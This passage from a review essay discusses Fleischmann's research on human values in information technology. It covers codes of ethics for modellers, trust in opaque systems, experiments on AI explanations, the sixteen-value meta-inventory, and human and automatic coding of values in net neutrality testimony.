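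Fleischmann and his colleagues also studied what modellers thought of codes of ethics. *The Values of Computational Modelers and Professional Codes of Ethics* (Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes, 2010) reported results from the fieldwork before the book came out. For *The Societal Responsibilities of Computational Modelers* (2017), Fleischmann, Hui and Wallace surveyed modellers and interviewed some of them. They found a statistical relationship between modellers' values and their experiences of and attitudes to codes of ethics. The two themes of the interviews were that modellers should be faithful to reality and to users' values, and that codes should be built from the bottom up. The first theme is close to Mason's two covenants, but it refers to the user where Mason referred to the client. That difference would matter to Rosemary, whose employer may want something different from the system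 than she does.

*The Societal Responsibilities of Computational Modelers* concludes that people who value universalism and benevolence may have a particular duty to advocate a code of ethics and help develop it. They are probably the most willing to do so, but the claim about duty seems backwards. It implies that modellers who care little about other people's welfare owe less, even though their conduct is what a code most needs to change.

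One experiment raises doubts about whether a code changes decisions at all. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 11 short ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and explicitly told some of them to consider the ACM code (North Carolina State University, 2018). Those participants' decisions did not differ observably from the control group's. The experiment did not test a code that an employer enforces or one that modellers write for themselves, so it does not undermine the preference for bottom-up codes. But it suggests that adding a sentence about transparency to the ACM code would have done little by itself.

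### Trust without seeing inside

Fleischmann and Wallace argue that users need transparency to trust a model. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, denies this. Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse at first and gradually stop. Shen argues that being able to run a system at will is both necessary and sufficient for trusting it, and that seeing inside it is neither.

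The argument begins with what Shen calls a contract, which sets out the tasks the user trusts the system to do, the range of data on which it must do them, and what counts as success. The user then gathers evidence of the system's behaviour from tests, past performance or mathematical proofs. In a simplified form of Shen's notation, the system's trustworthiness is P(S = 1 | B), the probability that it will fulfil the contract (S = 1) given this evidence (B). Explaining how the system works matters only if it improves the estimate of this probability.

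With Shen's approach, Rosemary could learn a good deal about the system without reading any documentation. She could enter the indicators from past years and compare the system's recommendations with what the market did next, or change one of this week's figures at a time to see what moves the recommendation away from 90 per cent.

But serious downturns are rare, so she would have few cases to learn from, and the modellers may have used those same years to build the system. Good results on data used to build a model are weak evidence of how it will handle new events. In a year of weekly use she has seen only about fifty recommendations, perhaps none of them before a crash. Shen accepts that interpretability, the ability to understand a model's internal logic, can help here because it may require less data and can work with a loosely specified contract. He also warns that an explanation may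 itself be untrustworthy, and that a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

Shen concentrates on trust between a person and a tool, and mostly sets aside cases where someone else, with different values and incentives, controls the tool. Rosemary's is such a case. She could not learn from a record of good predictions whether the modellers had set the system to take more risk than the pensioners would want, unless she knew to test for it. A court could not learn the grounds for a particular decision from that record either. Shen's objection therefore refutes the claim that trust always requires transparency, but not the arguments from responsibility and conflicting values.

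Whether explanations improve decisions is a separate question, and recent experiments have had mixed results. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled studies in which people classified texts with help from AI. It measures the value of an explanation as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions when they had to spot deceptive texts. Explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any relevant information that people did not already have.

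*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and varied how persuasive they were. The explanations did not meaningfully improve people's average accuracy or how well their confidence matched it. They made people rely more on the AI's predictions, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. People also took longer to decide.

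A fluent argument for holding 90 per cent in shares could therefore leave Rosemary worse off than no explanation. It would make her more likely to follow the system without making her better at judging when it is wrong, and her employer already gives her enough reason to follow it. However, the explanations in this experiment were arguments for a prediction, whereas Fleischmann and Wallace proposed documentation, testable assumptions and open components. The 2025 analysis suggests that these would help Rosemary decide insofar as they tell her something she doesn't know, such as which indicators the system leaves out or how much risk it assumes the fund can bear.

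## Finding values in text, and what later researchers took up

The book's third case study concerns the values that people express in public writing and speech. Fleischmann could survey and interview modellers because their laboratories gave him access, but senators and telecommunications executives are harder to reach. Cheng, Fleischmann and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of Innovation and Wealth in the Net Neutrality Debate*, note that such people may not want to spend time on a questionnaire or risk answering it. People may also misjudge or misreport their own values. Speeches and testimony already exist, so a researcher can compare several years of them without needing the speakers to take part.

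Witnesses polish their testimony to persuade, so the values they express may differ from those they hold. This matters less in a study of a public debate, where the arguments are the subject, but labelling text cannot simply replace a survey.

Finding values in text through content analysis, a method of labelling text systematically, requires a list of values to use as labels. Researchers had designed most existing lists for questionnaires. Cheng and Fleischmann built their meta-inventory in 2010 for use in both questionnaires and content analysis.

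### Sixteen values from twelve lists

Cheng and Fleischmann compared 12 inventories of values published between 1962 and 2006. Four, including Rokeach's and Schwartz's, cover the values of individuals in general. Six concern management or work, one concerns consumers, and one is the list that Friedman and her colleagues wrote for technology designers. The shortest has four values and the longest has 66 entries.

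Cheng and Fleischmann dropped entries that are not values, such as "customers" and "my co-workers" in a questionnaire for managers. They grouped the rest into 48 value concepts and kept the 16 found in at least five inventories: freedom, helpfulness, accomplishment, honesty, self-respect, intelligence, broad-mindedness, creativity, equality, responsibility, social order, wealth, competence, justice, security and spirituality.

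The result depends heavily on how Cheng and Fleischmann grouped similar terms. The word "freedom", for example, is in only three of the inventories. "Independence" or "independent" is in four, and "autonomy" is in four by their count, so none of these words would have passed alone. Merged with "liberalism" and "choosing own goals", they formed a concept found in nine inventories, a total that only helpfulness matched. One of the nine is doubtful, because their table lists "autonomy" for a consumer survey, but their description of the survey's nine values does not include it. Freedom would still pass easily with eight.

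The merger makes sense for counting, but it loses distinctions that matter in a dispute. An internet provider may want freedom from regulation while its customers want freedom from interference by the provider, and both would get the same label.

### Privacy, trust and the five-inventory rule

Privacy is in two of the 12 inventories and trust is in three, so both fall below the threshold. Both are central to information technology, but only one of the inventories was about technology, while half were about work. The rule measures how often a concept appears in these particular inventories.

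Competence, by contrast, passes with exactly five inventories, three of them about management. It reaches five partly because Cheng and Fleischmann count "organizational responsibility" as competence, since the source inventory defines that term as reducing waste and increasing efficiency. With more lists about technology and fewer about management, privacy might have passed and competence failed. The inventories are also not independent. The consumer survey drew on Rokeach's list, so some of his values could count twice.

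Some of the values in the technology list are kept only under broader names: informed consent under honesty, universal usability under helpfulness, and freedom from bias under equality. But honesty and consent are different, since a browser can truthfully tell users about each cookie and still accept it without their consent.

Cheng and Fleischmann call the threshold a rule of thumb and expect researchers to adapt the list. They also keep it short because coders can hold 16 categories in mind more easily than Schwartz's 56. This is a fair defence of the list as a starting point, but anyone studying information technology has to know to add privacy and trust back.

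The 2010 paper left validation to later work. In *Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*, a dissertation that Fleischmann supervised, Cheng (2012) re-examined the same 12 inventories and counted 44 concepts instead of 48. The same 16 made the final list, three of them under new names. The grouping therefore depended on judgement, but the resulting list was fairly stable.

### Trained coders and the net neutrality hearings

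Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should not discriminate among the lawful content and services on their networks. Cheng and colleagues studied 28 written testimonies on whether regulations should require it. The testimonies came from a 2006 US Senate hearing and a 2008 hearing of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator. Coders labelled each sentence with any values it stated or implied.

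To check that the labels did not depend on who applied them, the researchers had two people code some of the same text. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the proportion of sentences on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses the label. Kappa is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a value is rare. In one of Cheng's tests, one coder found broad-mindedness in 11 of 356 sentences and the other found it in none. They agreed on 97 per cent of the sentences, but kappa was 0, because anyone who never used the label would have agreed with the first coder just as often.

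In a pilot study with Schwartz's 56 values, coders used only 17 of them repeatedly. Agreement, measured by kappa, reached 0.61, the conventional threshold for "substantial", on only two. Cheng and colleagues then merged and redefined Schwartz's values to make ten broader ones. Kappa for these ranged from 0.77 for wealth to 0.32 for effectiveness, and was even lower for two values that coders rarely used. Cheng's dissertation gives the same figures for a small sample of 226 sentences.

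Supporters of net neutrality invoked innovation more often than opponents did (125 times to 36), while opponents invoked wealth more often (344 times to 195). Both differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers tested ten values and also looked for differences between stakeholder groups and between hearings, so one chance result would not be surprising. The wealth finding has some extra support because the pilot found the same difference at the 2008 hearing using Schwartz's own categories.

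The counts are harder to interpret, because a label records that a witness brought up a value but not what the witness said about it. Opponents who argued that regulation would undermine innovation were also invoking innovation. Coders also read wealth broadly, applying it to a sentence about changes "reshaping consumers' on-line experiences" because talk of consumers implies the pursuit of possessions. In the pilot, the same sentence had counted as "a varied life" and "influential".

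Cheng and colleagues suggest that supporters may have been thinking long term, since innovation now can bring wealth later. But witnesses could equally have picked whatever argument suited their side. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot always tell from testimony what a witness intended by an argument.

Cheng's dissertation applied the meta-inventory itself to a larger collection of 102 testimonies (9,513 sentences) from hearings in 2006, 2008 and 2011. Two coders tested the 16 values on samples, and Cheng revised the list after each round. In the first round, agreement on honesty and intelligence was no better than chance. One coder found competence in 63 sentences and the other in seven. Neither found spirituality. Cheng kept equality at first because it mattered to the debate, but the coders kept confusing it with justice, and kappa rose from 0.14 to 0.43 and then fell to 0.13.

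By the fourth round only six values were left: freedom, honour, innovation, justice, social order and wealth. Honour combined achievement with what the 2010 list had called self-respect, and the definition of justice now included equal treatment.

Trained coders can take account of context and notice when a definition is not working, but their labour is expensive. The search for agreement also limits what they can find, because values with an obvious vocabulary tend to stay on the list whether or not they matter most. Cheng and colleagues name security, privacy and accountability as critical to telecommunications policy, but security dropped out after the first round with a kappa of 0.28, and privacy was never on the list.

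### Paid readers and the Park51 controversy

A researcher can measure the values of a text's readers instead of asking coders to agree on the values in the text. Templeton, Fleischmann and Boyd-Graber did this in *Simulating Audiences* (2011), using Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The subject was Park51, a planned Islamic community centre in downtown Manhattan that opponents called the "Ground Zero Mosque".

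Every participant first completed a 21-question version of Schwartz's survey. Fifty-three of them then read news and opinion about the project, and each wrote a paragraph giving their own view. Another hundred rated how much they agreed with each paragraph, from 1 to 4. A further hundred rated how favourable each paragraph was to the project, from 1 (strongly against) to 4 (strongly in favour).

For each of Schwartz's ten values, the researchers compared readers who scored above the median with those who scored below it, using this model:

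A = b₀ + b₁V + b₂S + b₃VS

A is a group's average agreement with a paragraph and S is how favourable the paragraph is. V is 1 for the group that holds the value more strongly and 0 for the other. The last coefficient, b₃, shows how much the two groups differ in their response to a more favourable paragraph.

Each extra point in favour of the project raised agreement by 0.585 (b₂) among readers who cared less about security, but lowered it by 0.453 among those who cared more (b₂ plus b₃, which was −1.038). Universalism had the opposite effect, with a b₃ of 0.721.

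The other values mostly fit Schwartz's theory. In one direction around his circle from security, b₃ weakens to −0.48 for power, −0.26 for achievement and about zero for hedonism. In the other direction, it weakens to −0.36 for conformity, −0.27 for tradition and close to zero for benevolence, which is next to universalism. Self-direction is the main exception, at −0.17, because its position next to universalism would suggest a positive number. The overall pattern is better evidence that the survey captured something real than any single coefficient would be.

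Templeton and colleagues also trained a program to predict each group's agreement from the words of a paragraph alone. Every effect that was significant in the real ratings had the same direction in the predicted ratings, though fewer of the predicted effects were significant.

This method is quick, uses a well-tested survey and avoids arguments over what a sentence implies. But it does not identify the values a paragraph expresses. It shows that readers who care about security disliked paragraphs in favour of the project, but not whether those paragraphs mentioned security. It also requires opinion to divide neatly into two sides. Templeton and colleagues say the approach fails for nuclear power, where a text's framing seems to matter as well as which side it takes.

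### Automatic classifiers

Douglas Oard and Emi Ishita, who had worked on the first net neutrality study, joined Fleischmann in trying to automate the coders' work. Researchers usually score such a program with F1, which combines precision, the share of its labels that are correct, with recall, the share of correct labels that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the Japanese-language paper *人の価値観を表すカテゴリを対象にした複数カテゴリへの自動分類の試み*, Ishita (石田), Cheng and colleagues applied Schwartz's list of values to the 28 testimonies. Their best score was only 0.324.

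Takayama, Tomiura and colleagues (2014), in *A Word-Scale Probabilistic Latent Variable Model for Detecting Human Values*, did much better with Cheng's six values and 102 testimonies. Their program estimates which values, if any, each word expresses, and labels a sentence with all the values it finds in its words. It can also take the previous word into account, since "good ideas" suggests innovation while "idea" alone may just mean a thought. They trained the program on 101 testimonies, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every testimony.

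The model's F1 score averaged 0.737 across five of the values. Takayama and colleagues left out honour because it was too rare for any of the programs to learn well. A standard classifier using only individual words scored 0.717, so the more elaborate model added little.

They then compared the program with a human coder on 20 testimonies that two people had coded. They treated the first coder's labels as correct and scored both the second coder and the program against them.

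| Value | Agreement between coders (κ) | Second coder's F1 | Program's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Social order | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Justice | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Freedom | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Innovation | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Honour | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

Overall the program scored 0.716 and the second coder 0.722, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the comparison favours the program because it was trained on 82 other testimonies labelled by the first coder, an advantage Takayama and colleagues acknowledge. The program may have scored higher on justice only because it reproduced the first coder's idea of justice, which the second coder did not fully share.

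The program also misses values that depend on context. A coder gave the sentence "How do we continue this progress?" the label "honour" because of the sentence before it, which the program does not consider.

A trained program can label thousands more documents with little extra work, and one built on words is also fairly easy to inspect. Fleischmann, Takayama and colleagues later studied which words witnesses used to invoke each value in *Thematic Analysis of Words that Invoke Values in the Net Neutrality Debate*. This gives critics something specific to challenge, much as Fleischmann and Wallace wanted for computational models.

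People still have to label the training data. In *Text Classification in Practice*, Ishita (2019) found that a fairly modest amount may be enough, and that early in the process coders should label different documents instead of resolving their disagreements over the same ones. Ishita, Fukuda and colleagues report in *Cost-Effective Learning for Classifying Human Values* that earlier work found resolving disagreements, the more expensive method, becomes better later on. Labelling different documents saves money but doesn't show how much the coders disagree, which researchers need to know before they trust the program with a value like justice.

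### Later use and reception

Surveys of research on values in software engineering describe the list of 16 values. Researchers who study language models have taken up the broader aim of combining value inventories. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) cites the 2010 paper for the point that unifying theories of values can serve a wider range of applications. Cheng and Fleischmann reduced 12 inventories to 16 values, while Ren and colleagues kept all 453 values they collected from 44 inventories. They had less need for a short list because fatigue doesn't limit a program answering hundreds of questions.

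Ren and colleagues turned statements from the inventories into requests for advice. For example, a statement about hoping that people will know of one's connections to "big names" became a question about whether to hope for that. They put the questions to six language models, and GPT-4 Turbo rated each answer from 0 (no) to 10 (yes). Three of the models scored 8, 1 and 9 on this question. On Schwartz's values, all six scored high for security, benevolence, self-direction and universalism and much lower for power.

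This method has some of the problems of labelling testimony. It measures the values expressed in a model's advice, which may be what matters to the person asking, but this is not evidence that the model holds those values. The labels also depend on the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which was one of the six models being tested. Its judgements of relative scores were consistent with those of human annotators in 80 per cent of a random sample of cases.

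Recent work on detecting values in text is closer to what Fleischmann's team did, but it generally uses Schwartz's values. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, describe this as the typical approach and apply it to 74,000 English sentences. They report that programs can perform worse when they first choose one of Schwartz's broad groups, such as self-transcendence, and then rule out every value outside it. Cheng and colleagues had similarly noticed in their pilot that coders' disagreements did not follow Schwartz's divisions.

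Yeste (2026) also used Schwartz's values and found that, with the same amount of computing, a combination of specially trained classifiers outperformed language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Those models are small, so the result is weak evidence of how the largest would perform.

Schwartz's scheme has decades of survey data and a theory of how its values relate to one another. The meta-inventory has neither, and only six categories remained after its main test on real text. A researcher choosing a general scheme today therefore has good reason to prefer Schwartz's, although it also leaves out privacy.

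Reviews of *Information and Human Values* are hard to find, and its influence is easier to trace through the papers behind it. Even Takayama and colleagues, who include Fleischmann, take their definition of values from the 2010 paper and cite the book only alongside two other papers on how the team developed the meta-inventory. Ren and colleagues also draw on the 2010 paper. These examples suggest that researchers cite the papers more than the book, though there are too few to be sure. That would make sense because the book is a short synthesis, and anyone who wants to reuse the list or check an agreement figure needs the detail in the original studies.
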